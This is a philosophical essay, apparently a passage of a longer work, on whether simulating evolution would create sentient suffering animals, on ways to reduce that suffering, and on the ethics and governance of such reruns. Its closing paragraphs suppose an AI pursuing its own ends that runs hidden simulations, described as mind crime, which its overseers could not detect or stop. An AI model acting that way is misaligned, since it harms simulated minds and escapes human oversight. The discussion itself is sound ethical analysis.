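Birch thinks we can decide how to treat such systems without first settling the philosophical dispute. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel, which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to work out precautions. He counts adult insects and all adult vertebrates as candidates. He classes nematodes only as an "investigation priority", meaning that further research could plausibly make them candidates.

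He applies the same standard to copies. If a neuron-by-neuron simulation of an insect, fish or mouse behaves in the ways that made the real animal a candidate for sentience, the simulation is a candidate too. He admits that feeling might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but he thinks we should not risk assuming on those grounds that the simulation feels nothing. A perfect copy of a worm would not be a candidate, because the worm itself is not. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he imagines successors to OpenWorm that simulate a fly and then a mouse, and says he would then take the possibility of sentience seriously.

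Birch's book treats artificial evolution as a separate possible route to sentience. Current examples do not worry him. In a typical one, simulated robots with 410 neurons evolved ways of coordinating, but the connections between their neurons stayed fixed throughout each robot's life, so no individual could learn. He then imagines a population as complex as fruit flies evolving for thousands of generations in a realistic virtual world. If these animals began to tend their wounds, avoid places where they had been hurt, and accept some harm for a large enough reward, Birch would count them as candidates for sentience. They could not be imitating insects, because they would never have encountered one.

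A chatbot's statement that it is miserable is much weaker evidence. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings and of what people find convincing. A system can reproduce the signs of sentience because people treat them as signs, which Birch calls the gaming problem. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard, and nobody thinks it feels pain. Birch sees no such problem in a real animal, or in a neuron-by-neuron copy of one, because the animal has no information about our criteria for sentience.

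As evidence of feeling, evolved behaviour falls between the chatbot and the copied animal, and where it falls depends largely on the fitness function. If the programmer rewards limping, a limp is no better evidence than the robot's grimace. If animals only have to survive and breed, and limping evolves because it protects an injured leg, the evidence is much better. It would still be weaker than the same behaviour in a fish, because a fish shares ancestors and brain structures with us, and an evolved program might limp because of one crude rule that slows damaged legs. Several behaviours that fit together would be harder to explain by such a rule. The programmer could also record every neuron and check whether a single signal drives the limping, the learning and the trade-offs.

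If a rerun produced creatures with language, they could provide evidence of experience that no chatbot can. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing an AI by asking whether it easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and life after death, which they think come naturally to beings with experiences. The AI would have to be cut off from human writing about these ideas. Birch objects that a language model without its training text could hardly do anything, so the test would be useless for the systems people most want to assess. Creatures that evolved in a sealed simulation would never have seen human writing, and their abilities wouldn't depend on it. If they came up with the idea of ghosts on their own, that would be strong evidence that they had experiences, and some evidence that their speechless ancestors had them too.

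## Could evolution be rerun without the suffering?

A programmer who thought simulated animals might feel pain could change the simulation to reduce that pain. Each change would remove something that natural selection acted on in the original, and how much that matters depends on what the rerun is for.

### A score in place of death

Natural selection requires some animals to leave more offspring than others, but the rest need not starve. A programmer could let every candidate live comfortably, test them all and breed only the top scorers, so the only consequence of a low score would be having no offspring.

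Shulman and Bostrom favour an artificial environment for evolving intelligence, and point out that AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as theorem-proving and game tournaments. They also cite the computer scientist Shane Legg on scoring candidates with pure intelligence tests, in which small improvements reliably raise the score.

A programmer who ranked animals by ability and bred the best would need far fewer animals than nature uses. If an ability follows a bell curve and the best fifth of a group breeds, the parents are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the group's mean. If only the best two in 10,000 breed, the proportion for a bullfrog's eggs, the parents average about 3.8 standard deviations above it. Nature therefore discards 4,999 animals for each one that breeds, while the programmer discards four, but nature's progress per generation is at most 2.7 times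 as great. In practice its advantage is much smaller, because most tadpoles die by chance.

Ranking candidates on tests of intelligence would remove predators, hunger and disease, which cause most of the suffering in nature. Some suffering might remain, since a candidate that learns during its life needs a signal that it is doing badly, and that signal might hurt. The main drawback is that candidates can evolve to score well on a badly designed test without the ability it is meant to measure. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s and rewarded speed, some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. Someone building AI can change the test and try again, but ranking doesn't work for someone who wants to know what nature tends to produce, because the programmer has already decided to favor intelligence.

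### A few lineages in detail

Someone interested in one species could simulate its ancestors neuron by neuron and use averages for everything else, such as how many antelope a valley supports and how often a lion catches one. According to *Welfare biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this would suit studying the values that civilisations develop, and the trillions of background animals would have no experiences.

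If 10,000 ancestors were alive at any given time over 500 million years, their lives would total 1.6 × 10^20 organism-seconds. That is about the total for all human lives so far, and a quintillionth of the high estimate for a full rerun. On an invented planet, though, we might need a full run to find out which lineage to follow.

The post's author accepts that using averages would defeat the purpose of studying evolution itself, for example how cooperation or tool use arises. One reason is that averages describe typical animals, and evolution starts with unusual ones. If a useful mutation turns up once in ten million births, a species with a billion births per generation gets it about a hundred times each generation. In a detailed sample of 10,000 animals, it would turn up about once every thousand generations. The programmer could insert mutations at the right rate, but finding that rate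 was probably part of the reason for the run.

Even a study of values might have to cover distant evolutionary history. One argument is that an AI's values come from its training, which reflects human culture, which in turn reflects how mammals evolved to raise young and live in groups. A superintelligence trying to predict other AIs would therefore need to simulate some of that ancestry.

The author also suggests how a machine might avoid simulating anyone. Animals that help raise each other's young tend to be clever and empathetic, so concern about suffering may be common among intelligent species. A machine could cooperate with others on that assumption. The author's one exception is the octopus, which is intelligent and solitary. A machine can't learn from the history of mammals how often octopus-like species build civilisations.

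### Leaving out the worms

Nematodes make up at least 95 per cent of the animals in the census by Eukaryote Writes Blog, so leaving them out would remove nearly all the individuals. The reduction in computation is much less certain. It would be about half if Cotra is right that small brains together perform about as much computation as large brains together. It would be similar based on neuron counts in the census, where nematodes have 40 to 50 per cent of all neurons. But if a fish neuron takes as much computation as a human one, nematodes account for at most 2 per cent of the total.

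Leaving out nematodes would also be a poor way to reduce suffering, because they are among the animals least likely to feel anything. Leaving out mites, springtails, insects and plankton as well would remove animals more likely to feel something, and fewer than one animal in 10,000 would remain. Fish eat plankton and birds eat insects, so the programmer would need to replace the missing animals with a rule for how much food each patch of sea or forest provides. A simulation like this would probably be good enough for studying how vertebrate brains evolve, but not for studying ants.

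The programmer could not apply this from the start, because our own ancestors were tiny wormlike animals for tens of millions of years. It would also remove most parasites, which would spare their hosts a great deal of suffering but might change the hosts' evolution in ways that are hard to predict. The biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that parasites are a main reason why so many species reproduce sexually, since shuffling genes gives the young defences that the parasites have not adapted to. Without parasites, some simulated species might evolve to clone themselves.

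### Animals that only act hurt

A rerun could instead keep the chases and wounds if the simulated animals felt nothing. The philosopher David Pearce, who argues that biotechnology should abolish suffering, asks in HedWeb's *Objections* whether advanced beings would create simulated creatures that suffer when they could simulate the behaviour alone, as we simulate the weather. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, describes something similar for people. A simulator interested in one person could fill the rest of the world with "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated person notices nothing odd. Bostrom is unsure how much computation this would save, and he thinks it may be impossible for anything to behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

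A mite would be easier to imitate than a person, especially if its only role is to be eaten. In a rerun, though, brains evolve by selection, and the programmer doesn't choose how they produce behaviour. If Searle or Tononi is right about consciousness, animals simulated on an ordinary computer feel nothing, so there is no suffering to remove. Pearce leans towards this view. If functionalism is right, any brain organised closely enough like a suffering one also suffers. The programmer could then remove the suffering only by changing how the brains work, which might change what evolves.

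Philosophers of religion have also discussed simulated worlds full of suffering, but they assume that the suffering is real. The problem of natural evil is why a good and all-powerful God would allow disease, earthquakes and predation, which no human seems to have chosen. In *Natural evil*, Dainton suggests that we live in a simulation and that its builders are to blame, much as the designers of a violent video game are responsible for its violence. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups this "simulation solution" with older attempts to blame such evils on the first humans' sins or on demons. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) argues that it avoids problems that both older explanations face. Unlike the usual story of the Fall, for instance, it can account for animals suffering for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed.

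The simulation solution describes a faithful rerun of evolution with the suffering left in. It needs what Dainton calls "fully sentient beings", because otherwise there would be no evil to explain. Crummett adds that the builders might have been reckless, not malicious. Perhaps they didn't realise we would be conscious, although they must have known there was some chance.

Bostrom briefly imagines a simulation without suffering, in which the simulators skip parts of people's lives and insert false memories of those parts, so that all memories of suffering are illusions. He calls this farfetched and notes that nobody can take it seriously while suffering.

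Skipping parts of a life is more practical when an animal is about to die. If Kahane is right that selection does not act on pain after an animal's last chance to breed, removing that pain from a simulation would hardly change what evolves. The program could switch off an animal's brain when a predator's jaws close and leave the body to be eaten. In Horta's cod example, each young fish suffers only for the ten seconds before it dies, so this could remove nearly all the suffering he counts.

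It would do much less to reduce suffering from hunger and illness. A starving animal may recover, and often the only way to find out is to keep simulating it. The programmer could end the lives of animals too weak to recover, but not of those that still might. Some animals also respond to the cries of a dying relative, so the program would have to keep producing those cries.

### What pain does

Whether animals could do without pain depends on what pain does. Some of its functions don't seem to require feeling. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before it hurts, because nerves in the spinal cord trigger the movement without a command from the brain. The spinal cord can also learn. James Grau and colleagues cut the connection between rats' brains and the lower part of their spinal cords, then shocked a hind leg whenever it hung down. The rats learned to hold the leg up, although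 their brains received no signal from it.

People born unable to feel pain show what happens when the whole system is missing. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. One boy performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals, and he died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. All six people the researchers examined had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood. Most had also had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time.

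Pain also prompts small adjustments that people hardly notice. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists studied a Canadian student, known as Miss C., who felt no pain. She did not shift her weight when standing or turn over normally in her sleep. This damaged her joints, and she died of infections at 29.

So animals need something that serves the same function as pain. But these cases don't show that it has to hurt, because the people in them lacked the nerve signals as well as the feeling.

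Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy, came closer to testing whether a warning signal can replace pain. Leprosy destroys the nerves that carry pain, so his patients kept injuring their hands and feet. His team built sensors that warned them of dangerous pressure with a sound or a light, but the patients tended to ignore the warnings. The team then used electric shocks on a part of the body that still had feeling, but some patients switched the device off when they wanted to finish a job. Brand concluded that a warning does not work if the person can overrule it.

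A programmer could build a warning signal that simulated animals couldn't switch off. The animals would have to weigh it against hunger and curiosity, as the bumblebees weighed heat against sugar, and the signal would have to make them work to end it. But a functionalist might well call a signal like that pain.

Some people with damage to a brain region called the insula say that they feel pain but do not mind it, a condition called pain asymbolia. They may smile at a pinprick and fail to pull away. This suggests that pain protects animals largely because it is unpleasant, so an animal that felt pain without minding it would be in nearly as much danger as one that felt no pain at all.

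### Shifting the scale upwards

Pearce's best-known proposal would keep motivation without bad feelings. He thinks genetic engineering could let people and animals live on "gradients" of well-being, where they would always feel good, but less so when in danger. Someone whose hand came too near a flame would drop from bliss to contentment, and would move the hand to get the bliss back.

The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, gives this some support. Doctors reported in 2019 that she had felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life, apparently because of a rare genetic change. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family, and she was unusually cheerful. But she sometimes burned herself without noticing until she smelled the burn, and doctors found serious damage in her hip that had caused her no pain. She managed with medical care, which a wild animal would not have.

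Learning theory also gives partial support. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and the best choice depends on how its options compare. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best choice if all the options last equally long, but an animal's choices can affect when it dies. Suppose an animal can feed in a rich meadow, where it gets 5 units of reward a day for four days before a predator kills it, or in a poor but safe wood, where it gets 1 unit a day for ten days. The meadow is better, by 20 to 10. If the programmer adds 3 to each day's reward, the wood is better, by 40 to 32, because the animal receives the bonus on more days.

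The animal has become more cautious than natural selection would have made it. The programmer can correct this by having the learning rule count 3 units for each of the six days the animal would be dead in the meadow. The totals become 50 and 40, which restores the original gap of 10.

The shift might not make the animals feel any better. If every stored number is 3 higher but their brains otherwise work exactly as before, a functionalist has no reason to think that their experience has changed. A state is presumably bad because of what it does, such as driving the animal to escape and crowding out everything else. To improve the animals' lives, the shift would have to change how their brains work, and that could affect which of them breed.

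The model that Groff and Ng corrected gives a rough estimate of how much incentive animals would lose without suffering. In the model, an animal's incentive is the gap in feeling between success and failure. Forbidding suffering and putting all the resources into enjoyment would narrow that gap. With nine failures for each success, it shrinks by 17 per cent if feeling grows as the cube root of the resources used to produce it, 5 per cent for the square root and 0.4 per cent for the power 2/3. With the bullfrog's 4,999 failures for each success, the loss is under 1 per cent in all three cases, because a species that divides its resources among so many failing animals can give each of them very little suffering anyway.

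In this crude model, incentives remain fairly strong without suffering. The model also implies that suffering would tend to evolve again, because a mutant that suffered a little would have a slightly stronger incentive. The programmer would have to remove those mutants, and so would need to recognise suffering in brains that nobody designed.

### Which purposes need a faithful rerun?

Dainton asks how a world could resemble ours yet contain far less natural evil. He wonders whether well-chosen starting conditions would be enough, whether the laws of nature would have to be slightly different, or whether someone would have to intervene occasionally. Crummett finds it "unimaginable" that evolution could work while producing only animals immune to disease, disasters and ageing.

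Interventions that affect only dying animals should change the results least. Making food plentiful or removing predators is riskier, because animals evolve in response to scarcity and predation. A programmer could test a change by simulating a small island with and without it and comparing what evolves over a few thousand generations. Camera-like eyes and echolocation each evolved more than once on Earth, so a simulation with less suffering that ran just as long without producing either would be a doubtful guide to natural evolution.

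The next table shows what each purpose would require.

| Purpose | What has to stay | What could go |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Candidates that can improve, and tests that reward general ability | Predators, hunger, disease and early death |
| Studying one feature, such as eyes | The problem that the feature solves | Nearly everything else |
| Simulating human ancestors | The people | The experiences of most animals |
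| Learning what civilisations value | The ancestors of each intelligent species, and their social lives | Most other animals, once somebody knows which lineages matter |
| Learning how often intelligence evolves in nature | Scarcity, danger, bad luck and competing species | The last moments of dying animals, and perhaps the smallest animals |
| Learning how much animals suffer | Anything that might affect feeling | The hundreds of millions of years |

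A nearly faithful rerun is needed only to estimate how often intelligence evolves. A gentler simulated world would probably lead us to overestimate how common intelligence is, because danger slows its evolution. A study of suffering has to include suffering, but it doesn't have to simulate evolution. Simulating one pond in detail for a few years would probably teach us more about tadpoles than simulating 500 million years of history.

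## Would it be wrong to run such a simulation?

Anyone who reran evolution almost faithfully would have to create an enormous number of animals, knowing that most would die young. Nobody is to blame for natural history because nobody chose it, but whoever chose to run the copy could be to blame for the suffering in it.

### Harm that stays inside the computer

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists mind crime among the ways a project to build a superintelligence could end in catastrophe. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* summarises the others. The machine might satisfy its goals in a way its programmers never intended, or turn much of the universe into infrastructure and leave humanity no room to develop. Mind crime can happen entirely inside the machine's own computer. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of an AI that predicts human behaviour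 by simulating people in enough detail that they are conscious, puts them through the situations it is testing, and then discards them.

This AI doesn't intend to harm the people it simulates. It aims to predict accurately, and another Alignment Forum page describes how that aim could lead it to run computations that are unusually likely to be persons. A biologist who faithfully reran evolution would be in much the same position. Calling the rerun a mind crime requires thinking that the animals matter morally, but not that the average simulated animal has a bad life, since torturing one prisoner is wrong however content the rest of the town is.

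In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation. He sees few problems with simulating a universe without life, which cosmologists already do without consulting an ethics board, and hardly more with simulating the evolution of plants. He thinks the problems start when a simulation includes minds. He would call it horrific for an intelligence agency to simulate conscious people to study how they react to torture, but perhaps acceptable if the simulated people were not conscious.

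Chalmers thinks a being matters morally if it is conscious. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious person unless the driver steers it into five "zombies", near-copies of people with no inner life. Most people he has polled would steer into the zombies. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1975 book *Animal Liberation* inspired the modern animal-rights movement, uses a narrower test, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. Chalmers rejects Singer's test because it would exclude imaginary beings he calls Vulcans, who think, perceive and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work.

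If a programmer removed every good and bad feeling from a rerun of evolution, the animals in it would no longer count on Singer's test, which requires a capacity to suffer or enjoy. On the other test, which requires only consciousness, the death of a conscious animal would still matter a little. But the Vulcans, the imagined beings without such feelings used to support that test, have scientific and moral goals, so the example gives weaker support for counting an animal as simple as a mite.

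Chalmers allows that barely conscious animals, perhaps ants, might count much less than people. But a faithful rerun would contain so many of them that they could still matter a great deal in total. If a mite or springtail counted a billionth as much as a person, the 10^19 soil arthropods alive at any moment would together count as much as ten billion people.

### Creating a second nature

Tomasik expects that people will be tempted to create virtual wildlife for many reasons besides science. Nature lovers might want to walk through the forests of the past, among animals with brains detailed enough to make them behave convincingly. Others might want monsters to fight in games, or a realistic living room with an insect in a spider's web. Some environmentalists might simulate wilderness for its own sake, with no human visitors. Each of these worlds would add to the suffering already in nature.

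It is disputed whether this objection needs the premise that suffering outweighs enjoyment. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned manuscript about seeding other planets with life, attributes that premise to everyone who had raised the problem before, including Tomasik and O'Brien. This fits O'Brien well, since he concedes that spreading wildlife beyond Earth might be good if wild animals generally lived good lives. It fits Tomasik less well, because he thinks nothing outweighs unbearable agony and so could object to a new ecosystem even if it contained far more pleasure than pain. Many people reject the value judgement behind his conclusion.

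*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* tries to do without either premise. It argues that "more pleasure than suffering" is too low a standard for creating new beings, because they cannot consent, will face harms they can hardly avoid, and have no easy way out. The standard is also vague. One person may think that a turtle's enjoyment of her meals makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while another thinks that nothing makes up for burning alive in a wildfire. The paper adds that there is little evidence that nature meets the standard. On this view, a substantial risk of severe and widespread suffering is reason enough not to seed a planet.

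One of the author's supporting points applies less well to simulations. A living planet might last for trillions of years, and nobody could easily undo the decision to create it, whereas a programmer can stop a program. But during a three-week run on the Sun-powered computer, a programmer who took an hour to decide whether to stop it would let another million simulated years pass.

The manuscript also answers an objection that its author often hears in conversation and calls the logger argument. The name comes from the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo, who wrote about the "logic of the logger", the idea that we should destroy animals' habitats for the animals' own good. The argument runs as follows:

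1. Suppose it is wrong to copy Earth's wildlife because life in the wild is so terrible.
2. Then we ought to get rid of the wildlife on Earth, for instance by killing it painlessly.
3. That is plainly wrong.
4. So life in the wild cannot be a reason against copying it.

The author rejects step 2. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child intending to abandon it, but they don't conclude that anyone should kill orphans. Some reasons against killing are not reasons for creating. For example, most animals seem to want to avoid death, and exterminating them might make people more callous.

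I expect this reply to satisfy most readers, but it is weaker for someone who judges every act by the total of pleasure minus suffering and believes that nature's total is negative. That person can oppose extermination only because of its side effects, such as callousness. So the logger argument still has some force against the critics who rely most on that total.

Someone who thinks it was wrong to start a rerun might also think it wrong to delete the animals alive in it. The programmer could instead save the simulation and pause it. The animals would feel nothing during the pause, and the programmer could take years to decide whether to resume the simulation, change its world or end it.

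### A ban until 2050

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, has called for a worldwide ban on research that could create artificial consciousness. He put an early version of this proposal to European politicians in *Should we fear* (2018), urging them to distinguish artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness. He makes the case more fully in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), where he describes biological evolution as the first "explosion of negative phenomenology" on Earth, meaning a huge increase in experiences that the beings having them would rather avoid. He wants to prevent a second explosion in machines. A faithful rerun of evolution would fit that description unusually well, because it would repeat the first explosion.

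His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable.
2. We have no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything other than living creatures, so nobody can calculate the risk.
3. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.
4. Until 2050, there should therefore be a global ban on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

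He would pair the ban with research into what suffering is. The results could justify ending it early or extending it.

These steps require a serious risk of suffering, not that suffering outweigh enjoyment. Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. Mlsbt's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *The problem of artificial suffering* (2021), claims that the argument works without that assumption in most theories that judge acts by their consequences. This seems too generous, because someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, and expects artificial minds to be mostly happy, would count the lost happiness against the ban. Such a person might still accept a delay, because a few decades of research could make a much longer future better.

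Metzinger also proposes four conditions that anything must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Some of the states in that model must be bad for it. It must also be unable to recognise the model as a model, so that the pain seems undeniably real. He does not claim that meeting all four is enough, but blocking any one should prevent suffering.

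A programmer who designed each brain could try to block one, but in a rerun natural selection would shape the brains. Recognising one's own self-model as a model takes extra processing, and he thinks brains seldom evolved to do it because it brought no reproductive advantage. Selection for survival in a simulation would probably produce the same result.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), a published reply, calls the argument unsound as it stands and says it makes a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing something is. If the alleged error is treating computers as things that could suffer, this is Searle's objection again, and anyone less than certain of that objection must still accept some risk that the simulation would cause suffering. The reply also describes the predicted harm as "human-like suffering", but Metzinger stressed that machines might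 suffer in ways we could not imagine or even detect.

No government has adopted the ban, and if it ended in 2050 it would probably expire before a faithful rerun became feasible. Until then it would apply mainly to small experiments, such as evolving populations of networks as complex as a fly's brain. It might not cover even those, because a researcher who sincerely believed that simple simulated neurons feel nothing would not be "knowingly" risking anything.

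### What could justify it?

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers whether advanced civilisations might all come to see simulating their ancestors as wrong because of the suffering involved. He replies that creating a human race is not clearly immoral, and that we tend to see our own existence as having great ethical value. This is a reasonable point about simulated people, but it offers less support for rerunning evolution, which would mean simulating hundreds of millions of years of animal life before the first person appeared.

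Pearce, writing on HedWeb, doubts the point even for people. He thinks we believe existing life is worthwhile partly because we are biased towards whatever already exists. We look after children with genetic diseases, but we don't set out to create more of them. He also points out that computing power used to simulate a world like ours can't be used for a much happier one. This is a strong argument against rerunning evolution for the sake of the lives in the simulation, but not against doing it to find out how often intelligence evolves, because that can't be learned from a simulated paradise.

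A defender could argue that the resulting civilisation would make up for the animals' suffering. Kahane considers this argument about real history. He accepts that friendship, knowledge and art may be worth far more than simple pleasures, but finds it implausible that the first handprint on a cave wall outweighed hundreds of millions of years of suffering. He also mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that at least a hundred very good human lives would outweigh one slightly worse than nothing.

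Parfit was writing about people, but we can try his ratio on animals. Suppose that only mammals count, that 100 billion are alive at a time and live for a year on average, and that half of them have slightly bad lives. Two hundred million years would then contain 10^19 bad lives. Outweighing them would take 10^21 very good lives, which is ten billion times the number of people who have ever lived. If only one rerun in a thousand produced a civilisation, that civilisation would have to outweigh the bad lives in all thousand.

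Even if the good outweighed the bad, the suffering would also have to be necessary. Kahane argues that we can regard past suffering as a necessary evil if there was no realistic way to get what we value without it. That may be true of our own history, since a slightly different evolution would not have produced *Homo sapiens*. But a programmer who wants intelligent minds could train them on text, or breed them using tests instead of famines to select among them. Kahane adds in a note that calling past suffering worthwhile would not make it permissible to bring about such a history on purpose.

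The programmer's best defense is that the animals would not otherwise exist. Kahane explains that even a small change in the weather makes different gazelles mate at different times, and soon every gazelle in the herd is a different individual. A programmer who made the simulated world gentler would therefore mostly replace its animals instead of helping them. If an act can be wrong only by making somebody worse off, the programmer wrongs only the animals whose lives are so bad that never existing would have been better for them. This objection rules out much less than the others do, but it probably applies to the tadpoles that starve within days of hatching.

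Some people value life itself, whatever it feels like. Tomasik describes the "panbiotic ethics" of Michael Mautner, who wants to spread life through the galaxy and would measure success in kilogram-years of living matter. His view doesn't support rerunning evolution in a computer, because simulated animals have no cells or mass.

A better argument for running the simulation is that we would learn from it. Scientists already harm animals in experiments when they judge the expected benefit large enough and have no gentler method, and a faithful rerun might be the only way to answer the question it was designed for. But the answer would save few lives, if any, and the rerun would involve far more animals than any laboratory. The argument is more persuasive against a total ban on small simulations, which might show whether simulated flies have anything like pain. Metzinger admits that there could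 be a "diabolic dialectic" here, because the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it. He also credits Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering, with the point that understanding suffering better would help people who wanted to cause it.

The simplest defence is that simulated animals feel nothing. In Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality*, Chalmers says he believes that simulated brains can be conscious, but concedes that he could be wrong, since nobody understands consciousness. He also says that a future inhabited only by intelligent but unconscious beings would be awful. A defender who says that nothing in the computer can feel therefore can't easily claim that the resulting civilisation would be valuable for its own sake. To make that claim, the defender has to say that feeling would begin somewhere between worms and intelligent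 beings, and that the animals that could feel suffered too little to matter.

### If advanced civilisations refuse

These arguments also affect whether we are living in a simulation ourselves. If advanced civilisations refuse on ethical grounds, the simulation argument's second possibility, that hardly any of them simulate their ancestors, gains support. Bostrom calculates the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated as

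f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become advanced, f_I is the fraction of those that contain anyone able and willing to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations run by each civilisation that contains such people.

Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives and that each interested one runs a million simulations. If 99 per cent refuse on ethical grounds, the interested fraction, f_I, is 0.01. The product of the three numbers (0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000) is then 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people like us are still simulated. The share falls to a half only when all but one in 100,000 refuse. Bostrom says that agreement about ethics would not be enough, because a civilisation would also have to stop its dissenters. *Why Make a Matrix?*, also on his website about the argument, says that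 even if you would never create a world like ours, many other people do not share your scruples.

Pearce argues on HedWeb that nearly all beings intelligent enough to run such a simulation would refuse to. He thinks an ancestor simulation seems acceptable only until somebody describes it as recreating Auschwitz, and that greater intelligence would bring greater empathy. He also considers the counterargument that we can have no insight into what such beings would want. If he is right, we have some reason to think that our own world, with its famines and parasites, is not one of their simulations.

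Concern for animals would affect the simulation argument less than concern for people. A civilisation could forbid reruns of evolution for the animals' sake and still simulate its human ancestors, with crude imitations of cows and worms. It could also forbid simulations of its ancestors but allow reruns of evolution, and a rerun that happened to produce creatures like us would add to the number of simulated observers.

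Bostrom also mentions a selfish reason for restraint. If a civilisation cannot be sure that it isn't simulated, it has to consider that its own simulators might reward or punish it for how it treats the minds it creates. Since those simulators could be in the same position, everyone might have this reason to behave well. The reason is weak because nobody knows what the simulators would reward, and they might care more about good science than about the treatment of simulated minds.

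### A laboratory, a company and a machine

A university research team would face the most checks, because it needs funding, computer time and journals willing to publish its work. But the rules on animal experiments do not apply to simulations. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so a team would need a licence to starve ten fish but not to starve a trillion simulated ones. The rules even encourage simulation by requiring researchers to use alternatives to animals, including computer models, wherever they can.

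Funders and universities could fill the gap with guidelines written for artificial minds. The philosopher Patrick Butlin and the computer scientist Theodoros Lappas proposed five in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). Under these guidelines, organisations should develop conscious systems only if this helps to understand consciousness or prevent suffering, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering. They should also move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and consult outside experts as they go.

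The five principles do not mention evolved populations or simulated animals, and their advice to move gradually is hard to apply to a rerun of evolution, because selection moves the population towards richer minds without anybody deciding that it should. The team could follow that advice only by stopping at intervals to test the animals and ask outsiders whether to continue.

Other recent work on digital minds is similarly general. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of 67 experts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, the median respondent gave about even odds that computers with subjective experience will exist by 2050. Its headline forecasts do not separate simulated animals from other systems. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom call for planning what kinds of digital minds to create, and the planning stage would be the right time to consider animals.

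A company could ignore most academic checks, and it might have a motive to create suffering. Metzinger warns that artificial suffering could become commercially attractive if it made AI systems learn faster, by giving them a motivation that worked across many tasks and couldn't be switched off by the systems themselves. A competitor that refused to use it would then fall behind. Probably only a law, or pressure from customers and staff, would stop this. At present, the price of computation does more than any of these to prevent large reruns.

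Companies may also overlook the problem because their safety work focuses on people outside the computer. In his 2019 paper *AI-GAs*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune proposed algorithms that would invent their own training environments and eventually produce general AI, much as evolution produced us. He wrote that the largest ethical concern specific to this method is that it tries to start a runaway process leading to intelligence greater than ours. The welfare of the candidates the process discards would need separate attention.

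An AI acting for its own ends would have no funder or customers to answer to, and confining it would not prevent mind crime, which can happen entirely within its own computations. People who controlled its hardware could look for unusual activity. They could be sure that it was not running a faithful rerun of evolution on today's computers, because none is powerful enough. A few thousand simulated flies would be much harder to find among its ordinary calculations.

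By the time an AI could use all the Sun's energy, people would probably be unable to stop it, so any restraint would have to come from its own goals. An AI that cared only about human beings might protect every person alive and still rerun evolution a million times to find out what aliens are like. To prevent this, its makers would have to give it some concern for animals, including simulated ones, before it became that powerful.
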